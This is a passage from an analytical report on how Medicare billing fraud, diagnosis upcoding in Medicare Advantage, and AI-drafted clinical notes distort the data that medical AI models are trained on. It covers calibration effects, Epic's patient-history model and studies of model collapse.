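The Better Medicare Alliance (2026), which lobbies for Medicare Advantage, had asked CMS to re-examine anomalous spending, especially on skin substitutes in 2024, before using the new model. Its members have money at stake, but the request is reasonable because a model fitted to one unusual year can carry that year's billing into later payments.

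### Fraud that makes no spike

The catheter scheme was unusually easy to see because it put billions of dollars through two billing codes that hardly anyone used. If the same group had spread its claims across every code in proportion to normal use, the false bills would still have come to nearly 1% of traditional Medicare spending, but spending under each code would have been only about 1% higher. That increase would have been hard to notice, since ordinary spending per person rose by about 6% in 2023 even without the suspended claims, going by the figures in CMS's 2026 announcement.

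CMS's test would have missed it too, by design. Commenters on the rule raised concerns about many services and products, including laboratory services, telemedicine, ventilators and diabetic supplies. CMS answered that some of these complaints covered entire claim types or hundreds of codes, and that a pattern visible only in the aggregate does not qualify. It had good reason to be strict, because its only remedy was to delete whole codes, and deleting hundreds of them would have badly distorted the calculation for honest groups. CMS also proposed a separate process for an ACO to request that its results be reopened if improper payments were found later.

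Developers have the same difficulty. They can't remove false claims by dropping a few billing codes when those claims look like everyone else's, as they also do when a clinic exaggerates the diagnoses of real patients. In 2026, a telehealth company called Aptihealth agreed to pay $300,000 to resolve allegations that included billing for visits that patients had missed. A claim for a missed visit looks the same as a claim for one that took place. Scattered fraud like this would probably shift a model's predictions about any one disease less than the false catheter claims could, but it could stay in the training data permanently.

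Skin substitutes fall somewhere in between. Medicare's spending on them rose from $250 million in 2019 to $10 billion in 2024, according to CMS, which has since changed how it pays for them and expects spending to fall by nearly 90%. That growth doesn't prove fraud, but in 2025 prosecutors charged seven people over $1.1 billion in claims for one type, grafts made from amniotic tissue. They allege that some defendants put the grafts on elderly patients, many in hospice care, whose wounds did not need them. If so, the claims recorded the treatment correctly but gave a false reason for it. A model trained on them could learn that superficial wounds call for expensive grafts, and checking whether patients had received the grafts would not reveal the problem.

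### The 2025 and 2026 prosecutions

The catheter scheme accounted for $10.6 billion of the more than $14.6 billion in intended losses in the Justice Department's annual round of health-fraud cases in 2025, which brought criminal charges against 324 people. Fortune (2025) reports actual losses of $2.9 billion across the cases. The amount paid is the right measure of the harm to insurers, but the amount billed is a closer measure of the harm to a training corpus. It is still a poor guide to the number of false records, because a single claim can be for $20 or $20,000.

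Prosecutors charged more people in the 2026 round than in 2025, but over less money. *2026 National Health Care Fraud Takedown* (2026), a page of press releases collected by the health department's inspector general (HHS-OIG), lists 455 defendants and more than $6.5 billion in alleged false claims. The drop in dollars doesn't show that fraud declined, because a single case made up most of the 2025 total. All these figures are for charges, and some cases may end in acquittal or conviction for a smaller sum. The authorities also brought two defendants in the catheter case back from Estonia.

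The totals also depend on what investigators find, and they keep finding more. *Noridian SMRC Conducting Post-Payment Review of Intermittent Catheter Claims for 2022-2023* (Watanabe, 2024) reported that in December 2024 a Medicare contractor was reviewing catheter claims from 2022 and 2023 that had already been paid. The review included A4351, the code whose growth had been too small to trigger the exclusion rule.

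In one of the 2025 cases, prosecutors in Illinois charged five people over a $703 million scheme in which some of the defendants allegedly used AI to make fake recordings of Medicare patients agreeing to receive products. According to the charges, they sold the patients' details to laboratories and equipment companies, which used the stolen and fabricated data to bill for things the patients had not requested, needed or received. Medicare and Medicare Advantage plans paid about $418 million of the $703 million, or 59%, compared with the 0.4% that Medicare paid in the catheter scheme.

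The fake recordings can't explain all of that difference, because the catheter group drew attention to itself by billing so much so quickly. But they do make it less reliable to check a doubtful claim by asking for the evidence behind it, since software can now produce a patient's voice giving consent. The allegation concerns recordings, not clinical notes, and there is no sign that anyone has trained a medical model on them. But the claims they supported that were sent to traditional Medicare would normally end up in the same research files as the catheter bills.

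## Diagnosis codes inflated for payment, and what models learn from them

Upcoding means recording more diagnoses or services, or more serious ones, than the facts support in order to raise payment. It is harder to spot than the catheter group's billing for supplies that never arrived, because the patient and the visit are usually real. An extra diagnosis raises payment especially directly in Medicare Advantage, which covered 55% of eligible people in 2025.

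### How a diagnosis raises the payment

Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors for each visit and procedure, so they gain little by listing every condition a patient has. A Medicare Advantage insurer instead receives a monthly amount for each member, however much care that person uses. If the amount were the same for everyone, insurers would lose money on sick members and try to attract healthy ones. CMS therefore pays more for members with a higher risk score, which it calculates from the diagnoses the insurer reports and from factors such as age and sex.

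Medicare pays insurers an added amount for each group of related diagnoses. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) gives the example of an 80-year-old man who does not qualify for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. In 2022, Medicare would have paid his insurer $6,726 before counting any diagnoses. Diabetes without complications would have added $1,284 and vascular disease another $3,620, for a total of $11,630. Across the 20 most common groups, one more diagnosis adds about $3,400 a year on average, whether or not anybody treats the condition.

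CMS bases each year's payment on the previous year's diagnoses, so a chronic disease that no doctor records this year does not count toward next year's payment. This gives insurers a legitimate reason to look for missing diagnoses, but also a strong incentive to find as many as they can.

### Chart reviews, home assessments and amended notes

In a chart review, an insurer's staff or contractors search a member's medical records for conditions that no claim mentions. This can catch real omissions, such as when a visit produced more diagnoses than the electronic form had fields for. But several lawsuits allege that insurers used the reviews to add codes and not to check the codes they had already submitted. According to MedPAC, some insurers and contractors also appear to use AI to pick the charts most likely to bring in money. Chart reviews were the only source for 9 million of the condition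 groups that insurers reported for 2022, and MedPAC estimates that these brought in about $24 billion in payments.

A health risk assessment is a survey of a member's health, which may be done at an annual check-up or during a home visit arranged by the insurer. It sometimes relies on members' own accounts of their conditions. MedPAC estimates that diagnoses found only in these assessments brought insurers $15 billion in 2023. Assessments and chart reviews, which share some diagnoses, together accounted for about $34 billion, or 8% of all payments to the plans.

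In *Medicare Advantage*, the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) counted 1.7 million members whose 2022 records contained a diagnosis from an assessment, or from a chart review linked to one, but no other visit, test, procedure or supply for that condition. These diagnoses led to an estimated $7.5 billion in payments for 2023. Either the diagnoses were wrong, or people with serious illnesses such as heart failure went without treatment. UnitedHealth Group and Humana received more than $5.4 billion of the total, according to the American Hospital Association (2024). The inspector general recommended restrictions on diagnoses found only in home assessments, and audits to validate them, but CMS did not agree to either.

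A doctor can also add a diagnosis to the note after the visit, sometimes for a good reason, such as a test result that arrives the next day. In January 2026, however, affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, a large health organisation based in California, agreed to pay $556 million over allegations that included improper additions. The central allegation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kaiser Affiliates Agree to $556 Million False Claims Settlement* (2026), was that between 2009 and 2018 Kaiser pressed its doctors to alter records after patients' visits in order to raise its Medicare payments. Two former employees brought the cases and will share $95 million.

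The settlement is the largest so far for fraud allegations in Medicare Advantage, according to KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud Settlement*. Kaiser did not admit the allegations and said in a statement that the agreement concerned "historical Medicare Advantage documentation practices" (Contra Costa Herald, *Kaiser Permanente affiliates pay $556M to resolve False Claims Act allegations*, 2026). The parties were two Kaiser health plans and three of its medical groups (HHS OIG, *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, 2026), so the insurers that profited from a diagnosis belonged to the same organisation as the doctors who could write it into the chart.

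### How much of the extra coding is false

MedPAC projects that Medicare will spend $76 billion more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. About $57 billion of this comes from plans attracting people who cost less than their risk scores predict, and another $22 billion comes from extra diagnosis codes. MedPAC expects members' risk scores to be about 10% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. CMS cuts every score by 5.9%, the legal minimum, which leaves them about 4% higher.

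MedPAC says that part of the $22 billion gap arises because doctors in traditional Medicare leave out conditions their patients really have, so the figure is not an estimate of fraud or of the value of false diagnoses. On the insurers' side, a memo that the Better Medicare Alliance issued on the day of the commission's report (Buck, 2026, *MedPAC*) cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the difference in coding at only 1.5% to 2%.

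The dispute is partly about MedPAC's method. MedPAC assumes that groups of the same age, sex, Medicaid status and institutional status are equally ill on average, and attributes any remaining difference in risk scores to coding. If people who choose Medicare Advantage were really sicker, its estimate would be too high.

Laboratory results give some independent evidence on this. According to MedPAC, Oseran and colleagues (2025) used them and medical records to measure how common several conditions were in Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare. After adjustment for age and sex, diabetes was more common in Medicare Advantage, but obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were not. Yet Kronick and colleagues (2025) found that Medicare Advantage insurers reported obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare did, and moderate kidney disease 56% more often.

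This makes it unlikely that a difference in health explains the gap for those conditions, but it doesn't show which programme's codes are accurate. Doctors often leave obesity uncoded, so a plan that reports it twice as often could be closer to the truth.

Evidence from company-owned clinics seems to count more strongly against the insurers. A working paper by Meyers and colleagues (2025), also described by MedPAC, followed patients whose doctors joined corporate primary care practices. The patients' risk scores rose by 25% after two years and by 35% after five, but they used no more care, and risk scores calculated from their prescriptions did not rise. If most of the new diagnoses had been real illnesses that doctors had previously missed, at least some patients would presumably have started taking medicine for them.

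### Why a billing audit misses an altered note

CMS checks the insurers' diagnoses through audits it calls risk-adjustment data validation. Auditors take a sample of an insurer's members and look in each chart for evidence of the diagnoses that raised the payment. The insurer must return the money for any diagnosis the chart doesn't support.

These audits have been small. For payment years up to 2017, CMS audited about 5% of contracts a year and sampled 201 members from each. Its audits of 2007 payments recovered $13.7 million from 37 contracts. In May 2025 the agency said it would audit every contract and take larger samples. A federal court then struck down the rule that let CMS apply a sample's error rate to the rest of the contract. The agency was appealing as of March 2026.

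Even a much bigger audit programme would miss a false code if the chart is also false. For example, if a doctor adds vascular disease to the note from a visit three months ago, without having examined the patient's circulation, the code matches the note. To catch this, auditors would also have to check when each line was written and why.

A developer might still hope to use audit results to clean a training corpus. The table shows how that could go wrong.

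| The patient | The chart | Result of the audit | The code as a training label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has the disease | Documents it | Passes | True |
| Has the disease | Doesn't mention it | Fails | True |
| Doesn't have it | Doesn't mention it | Fails | False |
| Doesn't have it | Someone added it later | Passes | False |

Dropping every code that failed would remove some true labels and keep the false ones that somebody had taken the trouble to document.

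### What a model learns from the codes

Assume that a group of similar patients has a disease with probability *p*, that every real case gets the code, and that a share *u* of the healthy patients gets it too. The share of patients with the code is then

*r* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*u*.

A model trained to predict the code will learn *r*. For a predicted probability *q*, the usual training penalty is −log *q* if the patient has the code and −log(1 − *q*) if not. Averaged over the group, this is −*r* log *q* − (1 − *r*) log(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *q* equals *r*. The true probability *p* affects this average only through *r*.

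Take 1,000 patients, with *p* at 10% and *u* at 5%. A hundred of them are ill. Of the 900 who aren't, 45 get a false code, so 145 have the code and the model predicts 14.5%. About 31% of the positive codes are false. The same rate of false coding does far more damage to a rare disease:

| True probability | Share of healthy patients with a false code | Model's prediction | Share of positive codes that are false |
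| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5% | 5.95% | 83% |
| 10% | 5% | 14.5% | 31% |
| 30% | 5% | 33.5% | 10% |

If the developer then tests the model on another 1,000 held-out patients from the same source, about 145 will have the code, and the model will have predicted 14.5%. The predicted and recorded rates match, so the model is perfectly calibrated to the records. A model that predicted the true 10% would appear to underestimate the risk by almost a third, and the developer would probably reject it.

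If every healthy patient is equally likely to get a false code, the model still ranks patients correctly, since a higher *p* always gives a higher *r*. But insurers choose whose charts to review and whom to visit at home, so some healthy patients are more likely to get a false code than others. Suppose that one patient has a 5% chance of disease and belongs to a group where 10% of the healthy get a false code, while another has a 10% chance and belongs to a group with no false codes. The model gives the first patient 14.5% and the second 10%. A clinic that used the model to decide whom to screen would call the lower-risk patient first.

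False codes also make a disease look milder than it is. Suppose 20% of people with the disease die within five years, against 2% of people without it. Among the 145 patients with the code, 69% have the disease and 31% don't, so about 14.4% will die within five years. A model that estimates survival from the code will therefore overestimate it for patients who have the disease.

If doctors also fail to record a share *m* of real cases, the model learns a rate of *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*u*. With *p* at 10% and *u* at 5%, as before, and 45% of real cases missing, that rate is exactly 10%. It would match the best national survey, even though almost half of the patients with the code would not have the disease.

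### How to expose the error

The most reliable check is to diagnose a sample of patients again, using doctors or laboratory tests with no connection to the payment. In the example with 145 codes, re-examining 100 of the coded patients would find about 31 without the disease. The sample should also include uncoded patients, to find cases that were never coded.

A cheaper option is to test the model on patients in traditional Medicare, where recording a diagnosis doesn't earn anyone more money. If the model predicts a rate of 14.5% and only 10% of these patients have the code, the gap could come from false codes in the training data or missing codes in the test data. MedPAC's work on Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare suggests that both may be common. Prescriptions and laboratory results can help to distinguish between them.

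The calculations above assume an idealised model with unlimited data. A direct experiment would train one copy of a model on the codes as billed and another on corrected codes, then test both on patients whose diagnoses independent doctors had confirmed. The hard part is getting corrected codes, because a settlement like Kaiser's ends a case without a court ruling on which individual diagnoses were false.

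Coding habits do distort one model in real use, CMS's own payment model. This statistical formula, fitted to traditional Medicare claims, estimates how much each condition adds to the cost of care. When doctors leave a condition off their claims, the formula attributes the cost of treating it to the patient's other characteristics, which inflates the prices assigned to those characteristics. Medicare then applies those prices to the longer lists of diagnoses that private insurers send.

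CMS has tried to fix the model by removing or merging the diagnoses that insurers seem to code most aggressively. It dropped angina, a type of chest pain, which the plans that code most intensively had reported 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare. Plans also reported diabetes with complications far more often and diabetes without complications less often, so CMS set the same payment for all three grades of diabetes. MedPAC estimates that the excess in 2024 risk scores would have been about 9% under the new version, compared with 18% under the old one.

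A developer of clinical AI could copy this approach, and a model that treated all diabetes alike would be less affected by upcoding. But it would also be less useful in medical care, because the complications of diabetes matter a great deal to a patient.

### Epic's model of patient histories

Comet, which Epic now calls Curiosity, is a model that Waxler and colleagues trained on Epic's Cosmos records. It depends heavily on diagnosis codes, but it also learns from laboratory results, drug orders and billed procedures, including codes for the level of service. Its inputs include no clinical notes, so it can't compare a code with the note behind it. It also has no direct way to learn that a code may mean something different under Medicare Advantage, because no token records the patient's type of insurance.

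The model estimates the probability of a diagnosis by generating many possible futures for a patient, one event at a time, and calculating the share that contain the diagnosis. To predict new cases of disease, Waxler and colleagues generated 60 futures for each of about 5,000 patients. If false codes had raised the recorded rate of a disease from 10% to 14.5%, about nine of a typical patient's 60 futures would contain the disease instead of six.

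The team compared how often diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures appeared in the simulations and in the same patients' records over the following year, and found strong agreement. This is good evidence that the model reproduces medical records, but the agreement would be just as strong if the records were inflated. The largest version also scored an AUC of 0.93 at predicting a diagnosis of chronic heart failure within a year of a change in cholesterol treatment. The inspector general found that a few insurers received most of the payments that assessments and linked reviews generated for certain conditions, including heart failure.

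Cosmos might have less of this problem, because it contains the records of hospitals and clinics, not the files that insurers send to CMS. It may therefore lack diagnoses that an insurer's reviewer finds and reports directly to CMS, but it would still include those that doctors add to charts under pressure.

The automated quality checks on Cosmos would probably miss a well-documented false diagnosis, because it leaves no gap and looks regular. The team's evaluations measured average performance and left the evaluation of particular patient groups to later work. A fairly simple first step in looking for payment-driven codes would be to compare predictions for Medicare Advantage members with those for similar people in traditional Medicare.

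Some of the model's predictions depend much less on billing. The team tested it on future blood-sugar results and the length of hospital stays, which are harder to inflate than a diagnosis. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reports that Yale researchers tested the model on 3,000 emergency patients with abdominal pain, and that it predicted later hospital admissions better than a conventional model did.

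Epic plans to build the model into its record software in March 2027, and 20 healthcare organisations were working to validate it in August 2026. Because these organisations treat the patients, they could re-examine some of the people the model flags, which an outside developer could not do.

### Whether AI scribes raise the bill

AI scribes may already be changing the codes that future models will learn from. These programs listen to a visit and draft the doctor's note, and some also suggest billing codes. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) cites American Medical Association surveys in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

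The best-controlled evidence comes from *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), which compared 698 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who didn't, over 1.2 million visits. The study measured billing in relative value units, the points Medicare uses to price a service. After adoption, doctors billed 0.04 more units per visit and 1.81 more per week than the comparison group, worth about $3,044 a year for each doctor. Insurers did not deny their claims more often.

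That is a small effect, and much of it may come from extra visits rather than coding, since the adopters also saw 0.8 more patients a week. At two units a visit, a plausible value for a routine follow-up, the extra patients would account for 1.6 of the 1.81 units. The doctors also chose whether to use the tool, so it may not have caused the rise. Holmgren and colleagues call for further research on whether the rise reflects more care, more accurate coding or upcoding.

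Other reports give larger effects but weaker evidence. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) collects several, some from companies that sell scribes. At Riverside Health in Virginia, the number of diagnoses per visit that count towards risk scores rose by 14%. At Texas Oncology, the number of diagnoses doctors documented per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. One health system gained $1,004 a month per provider, according to *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026), which describes a report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute. That is about four times the gain in San Francisco.

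Insurers have published their own totals. A Blue Cross Blue Shield study found that AI-assisted coding had raised costs by $942 million through 2025, according to *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026). Blue Health Intelligence put the figure at about $2.3 billion, according to TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*. Both figures should be treated with caution because they differ widely and because insurers benefit if the public blames hospitals for high premiums. The companies that make the tools also have an interest. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that they blame the billing system rather than the AI.

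Hardly anyone disputes that coding has become more intensive. Axios reports that insurers and providers in a working group at the Peterson institute agreed that it has. But the trend began before most doctors had an AI scribe. Trilliant Health found that the share of office visits billed under one common higher-level code grew from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023. It also suggests that if coding intensity rises after doctors adopt scribes, this could mean they had been billing too little before, partly because they feared fraud charges.

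Fuller recording and upcoding can produce identical totals. Suppose that 10% of a clinic's patients have a disease, but only 7% have the code for it because doctors forget to enter the rest. After the clinic buys an AI scribe, 9% have the code. The scribe may have captured two-thirds of the forgotten cases, which would make the new records better training data. Or the forgotten cases may still be missing, while about 2.2% of the healthy patients have gained a false diagnosis. A developer who saw only the codes couldn't tell which had happened.

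In a large study now under way, researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health plan to use Medicare claims to measure how scribes affect the number of diagnoses, the level of visits billed and total spending. Claims alone will show how much coding changed, but not whether the patients had the diagnosed conditions.

Meanwhile, some insurers are lowering codes. Dai and colleagues report that since October 2025, Cigna has automatically lowered many claims for complex visits by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one. The American Hospital Association complains in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that some insurers make such cuts without reading the medical records and often reverse them on appeal. If an insurer's database keeps the lowered code, a model trained on it will learn that some complex visits were simple.

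Recordings of visits would allow a much better check than codes or notes. Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that compare the audio with the signed note, which would reveal a diagnosis that nobody discussed. But according to GAO, some of the tools may not keep the recordings or transcripts.

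## AI-written notes as training data for later models

AI scribes write much of the text in patients' notes, and hospitals keep notes for years. Anyone who trains a model on recent hospital records is therefore training it partly on the output of earlier models. Some AI drafts contain errors that nobody removes. Accurate drafts are not contamination, but they could still make records more alike.

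### How many hospitals use AI to draft notes

In 2025, 73% of US non-federal acute-care hospitals used AI scribes, also called ambient documentation, and 34% used AI to write discharge summaries. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports these figures from an analysis of a survey of 2,203 hospitals. The share using any generative AI was 77%, more than double that of a year earlier.

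Other counts are a little lower. A nationwide study by researchers at Rollins School of Public Health found that 62% of 2,784 hospitals with Epic's record software had an ambient tool by 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* cites a 2026 survey of health systems that put AI note-taking at 68%. The Epic figure is surprisingly low, given that Richwine and colleagues found hospitals with Epic were about 20 percentage points more likely than others to use generative AI. The Rollins and Richwine studies probably define adoption differently.

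All of these figures count institutions, so a hospital where ten doctors are trying out an AI scribe counts the same as one where everybody uses it. In the surveys GAO cites, only 28% of clinicians used AI for notes or coding in 2026, and those who have a scribe don't use it for every patient. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a five-hospital study in which only some clinicians used it in more than half of their visits. A developer would need to know what share of the notes in an archive began as AI drafts, but no public figure seems to exist.

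### How model collapse works

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy when models are trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described it in a 2023 preprint, and it became widely known when *Nature* published their work in July 2024. They distinguished two stages, which Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Position*. Models first lose information about rare cases, then blend different kinds of cases until their output hardly resembles the original data.

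Suppose 2 of 1,000 radiology reports mention a rib fracture. A model that learns this rate perfectly and writes 1,000 new reports will mention one in two of them on average, but the number varies by chance. The probability that none of them mentions a rib fracture is 0.998^1000, or about 13.5%. If that happens, a model trained only on the new reports has no examples of rib fractures to learn from.

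If only one of the 1,000 new reports mentions a fracture, the next model learns a rate of 1 in 1,000, and the chance that the next round has no fractures rises to about 37%. The count can also rise by chance, but once it reaches zero it stays there. The chance that fractures have disappeared after four rounds is about 47%. A finding that appears in 300 of the 1,000 reports has almost no chance of disappearing over the same period.

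The way models generate text makes this worse. Developers usually set a language model to favour likely words because the text then reads more smoothly. Suppose that after "there is", a model gives "no" a probability of 90% and "a" a probability of 10%. A study by He and colleagues generated radiology reports at a temperature of 0.7, which means raising each probability to the power of 1/0.7 and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. In this example, "a" falls to about 4% and "no" rises to about 96%. Another setting keeps only the most likely words, stopping once their probabilities add up to 95%. Since "no" already exceeds 95%, the model never writes "a", and every report records the finding as absent.

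### Five generations of medical models

A study by He and colleagues tested what happens to medical text and images when models are repeatedly trained on earlier models' output. Their largest dataset was 216,307 chest X-ray reports written by radiologists at a Boston hospital. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the real reports and had it write the same number of synthetic ones. They then trained a fresh copy of the original GPT-2 on only the synthetic reports and had it write the next set. They repeated this until four generations had learned only from synthetic text. Because each generation started from the original model, the damage they found could not have come from training one model for too long.

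The team did the same with 790 mixed clinical notes, 1,000 notes on glaucoma patients in Beijing, discharge instructions from 9,464 hospital stays, and 9,781 chest X-rays with their reports. For the glaucoma notes they used Qwen3-8B, a newer model about 65 times the size of GPT-2.

By the fourth generation, the vocabulary of the radiology reports had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample the team analysed. In the mixed clinical notes, the number of distinct medical terms fell from 656 to 222. The models also became much worse at predicting real notes. Their perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for each next word, rose from 17 to 787.

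The vocabulary of the glaucoma notes more than tripled, but most of the new words were irrelevant, and terms for the different types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. A simple word count would have made the notes appear to be improving.

For the 9,781 X-rays, the model always received the real image and only the reports it learned from were synthetic, but the collapse still happened. The share of its reports that were unique fell from 96.2% at the start to 0.9% by the fourth generation. Its detection of critical findings fell from 80% to 8%. False reassurance, meaning a report of "no acute findings" when the X-ray showed a dangerous abnormality, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

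The team also trained an image generator on 5,534 real X-rays and then on its own output. The share of images that appeared to show men rose from 53% to 70% over four generations.

Two physicians edited 100 discharge summaries, 25 from each of four models, until they considered the text acceptable. The first model had learned from real summaries, yet the physicians changed 57% of its text. They changed 65% of the second model's text and about 88% of the text from the last two. Since even the first model was poor, these results are better evidence of a decline across the models than of the quality of the products hospitals buy.

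Some of the figures in the paper conflict:

| Measure | One version | Other version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in the overall safety score | 55% (from 0.843 to 0.381) | 70% |
| Reports calling the X-ray normal at the start | 40.1% | 60% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | Detection fell from 82% to 30% | Detection rose from 34.2% to 95.2% |

A drop from 0.843 to 0.381 is 55%, so the 70% figure is wrong unless it refers to another score. The starting share of normal reports is unclear, but both versions end at about 95%.

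The pneumothorax figures are more puzzling, because if 95% of reports call the X-ray normal, 95% can't also describe a collapsed lung. The software may have counted denials as findings. For the safety score, it searched each report for keywords and looked for a negation in the 30 characters before each one. In the common phrase "no focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pneumothorax", the word "no" begins 45 characters before "pneumothorax", so a search like this would count a collapsed lung. If so, the 95.2% may only mean that nearly every report contained such a phrase, and the true detection rate may have ended below 30%.

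### Which remedies worked

He et al. tried three remedies on GPT-2, starting with 5,000 real radiology reports. The table shows the results after four generations. At the start, perplexity on real reports was about 5.4 and the vocabulary was several thousand words.

| Training data in each generation | Perplexity on real reports | Vocabulary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 synthetic reports | 211.5 | 62 words |
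| More synthetic reports each time, up to 25,000 | 346.6 | 84 words |
| 25% real, 75% synthetic | 8.19 | 43 words |
| 25% real, 75% synthetic, with filtering | 8.09 | 93 words |

Mixing in real reports restored most of the model's ability to predict real text. Perplexity fell further to 6.81 when half of the data was real, and to 6.21 when three-quarters was real. But making a quarter of the data real did not make the model's writing more varied, and its vocabulary was even smaller than with no real data. The generation settings may be part of the reason, since they suppress all but the most likely wording. The team concludes that at least half to three-quarters of the data may need to be real.

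Adding more synthetic reports did not help. The team argues that it sped up the collapse, but the results varied so widely (the figure of 211.5 has a standard deviation of 209) that the difference could be due to chance.

The team filtered the reports by using a separate model to measure how closely each one resembled real reports. They kept the closest synthetic reports and favoured the most unusual real ones. This more than doubled the vocabulary to 93 words, which is still far too few for a radiologist. Filtering worked better for images, where the results from using a quarter of real data with filtering came close to those from using half without it.

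Testing on held-out synthetic reports would not have revealed the damage. The model trained only on synthetic reports had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own output, close to the perfect score of 1, but 211.5 on real reports.

Mixing and filtering both require a set of reports known to be real. He et al. had one because their radiologists wrote the reports between 2011 and 2016. A hospital can also use notes from before it bought an AI scribe, but those notes won't mention drugs introduced since then.

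### When old records stay in the corpus

In the main experiments, synthetic text replaced all the real text after a single generation. This is a worst case, because hospitals keep their old records and continue to see new patients.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained successive generations of small language models on simple children's stories. The original stories were also written by AI. For each new generation, the researchers either replaced the stories with the previous model's output or added that output to the collection. The error on test stories rose over the generations when they replaced the stories, and it rose faster at a lower sampling temperature. The error stayed level or fell when they added the output instead.

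The team also analysed a simplified linear model. If synthetic data replaces all earlier data, each generation adds as much squared error as the first, so after *n* generations the error is *n* times as large. If the data accumulates, the *i*-th batch makes up 1/*i* of the total and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error as the first. The total error is then the original multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error would be ten times the original with replacement and about 1.55 times with accumulation.

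Accumulation did not fully protect the models the team trained on photographs of faces. Their error still rose slowly, and the faces they generated lost details such as glasses, even though the original photographs were still in the training set. In medical images, the lost detail might be a small fracture.

Hospitals also receive new real data, which may be hard to tell apart from AI drafts. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) study this situation in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, using a model that only estimates the mean and spread of a bell curve. In round *t*, a share α*ₜ* of the new data comes from the current model and the rest from the real distribution. The model then makes new estimates from everything collected so far, without knowing which data is real. The estimates approach the truth if and only if the sum

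Σ (1 − α*ₜ*) *nₜ* / *Nₜ₊₁*

grows without limit. Here *nₜ* is the size of the new batch and *Nₜ₊₁* is the size of the whole collection after adding it, so each term is the share of the collection that is both real and new.

Any fixed share of real data, even 1%, is enough to learn a bell curve, but learning may be very slow. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the error in the mean shrinks about as fast as it would with only real data. If 90% is synthetic, the equations imply that halving the mean squared error takes about 32 times as much data, instead of twice as much. A bell curve also has only a mean and a spread to learn, while medical records contain thousands of diseases, some of which affect one person in 100,000.

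Other theoretical results are less reassuring. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) argues that accumulation prevents collapse but can't make models better from one generation to the next. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

These results are compatible, because a model can stop improving without getting worse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. They describe two teams that disagreed about a graph in which an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team called this collapse, while the other took it as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the catastrophic scenarios unlikely because developers keep their real data, but they take the threat to rare cases seriously.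 That threat matters greatly in medicine because missing an unusual disease can be fatal.

Old human-written notes reduce the share of AI drafts in training data only if developers use them. Suppose a hospital has ten years of human-written notes when AI starts drafting half of the new ones. AI drafts will make up about 5% of the archive after one year and 25% after ten. But treatments change, so a developer might train only on the latest three years of notes. Three years after AI drafting begins, half of those notes will be AI drafts.

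Nobody appears to have shown model collapse in a working hospital. In *Clinical Model Autophagy*, Shih (2026) calls for marking AI-assisted entries as a precaution, but acknowledges that the harm to patients is speculative and that nobody has observed it at scale.

### What clinicians change and what they miss

Clinicians edit AI drafts a good deal. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared 62,811 sections of AI drafts with the final versions. On average, clinicians deleted 3.4 sentences per section, replaced 0.8 and added 2.6. The edits often change clinical content. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, a study of 200 visits, edits to orders (40.0%) and symptoms (30.3%) were far more common than edits to style (7.2%). Such edits add new information from humans to the record, which was missing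 from the closed loop in He and colleagues' experiments.

Clinicians vary in how much they edit AI-drafted notes. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found 28 clinicians (13.5%) who changed their drafts heavily and four (1.9%) who left them almost untouched.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 acted or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes and found a verified error in 31.3% of the 565 draft notes. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In another consultation, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, and the draft recorded an aspirin allergy. That error might lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

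AI models both proposed and checked these errors. Clinicians upheld 20 of 21 in one sample and 12 of 12 in another, so most of them are probably real. The overall rate is much less certain, because the share of sampled notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard the checkers applied. In Fox and colleagues' *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians who rated 356 of their own AI-drafted notes reported accidental omissions in 18% of them.

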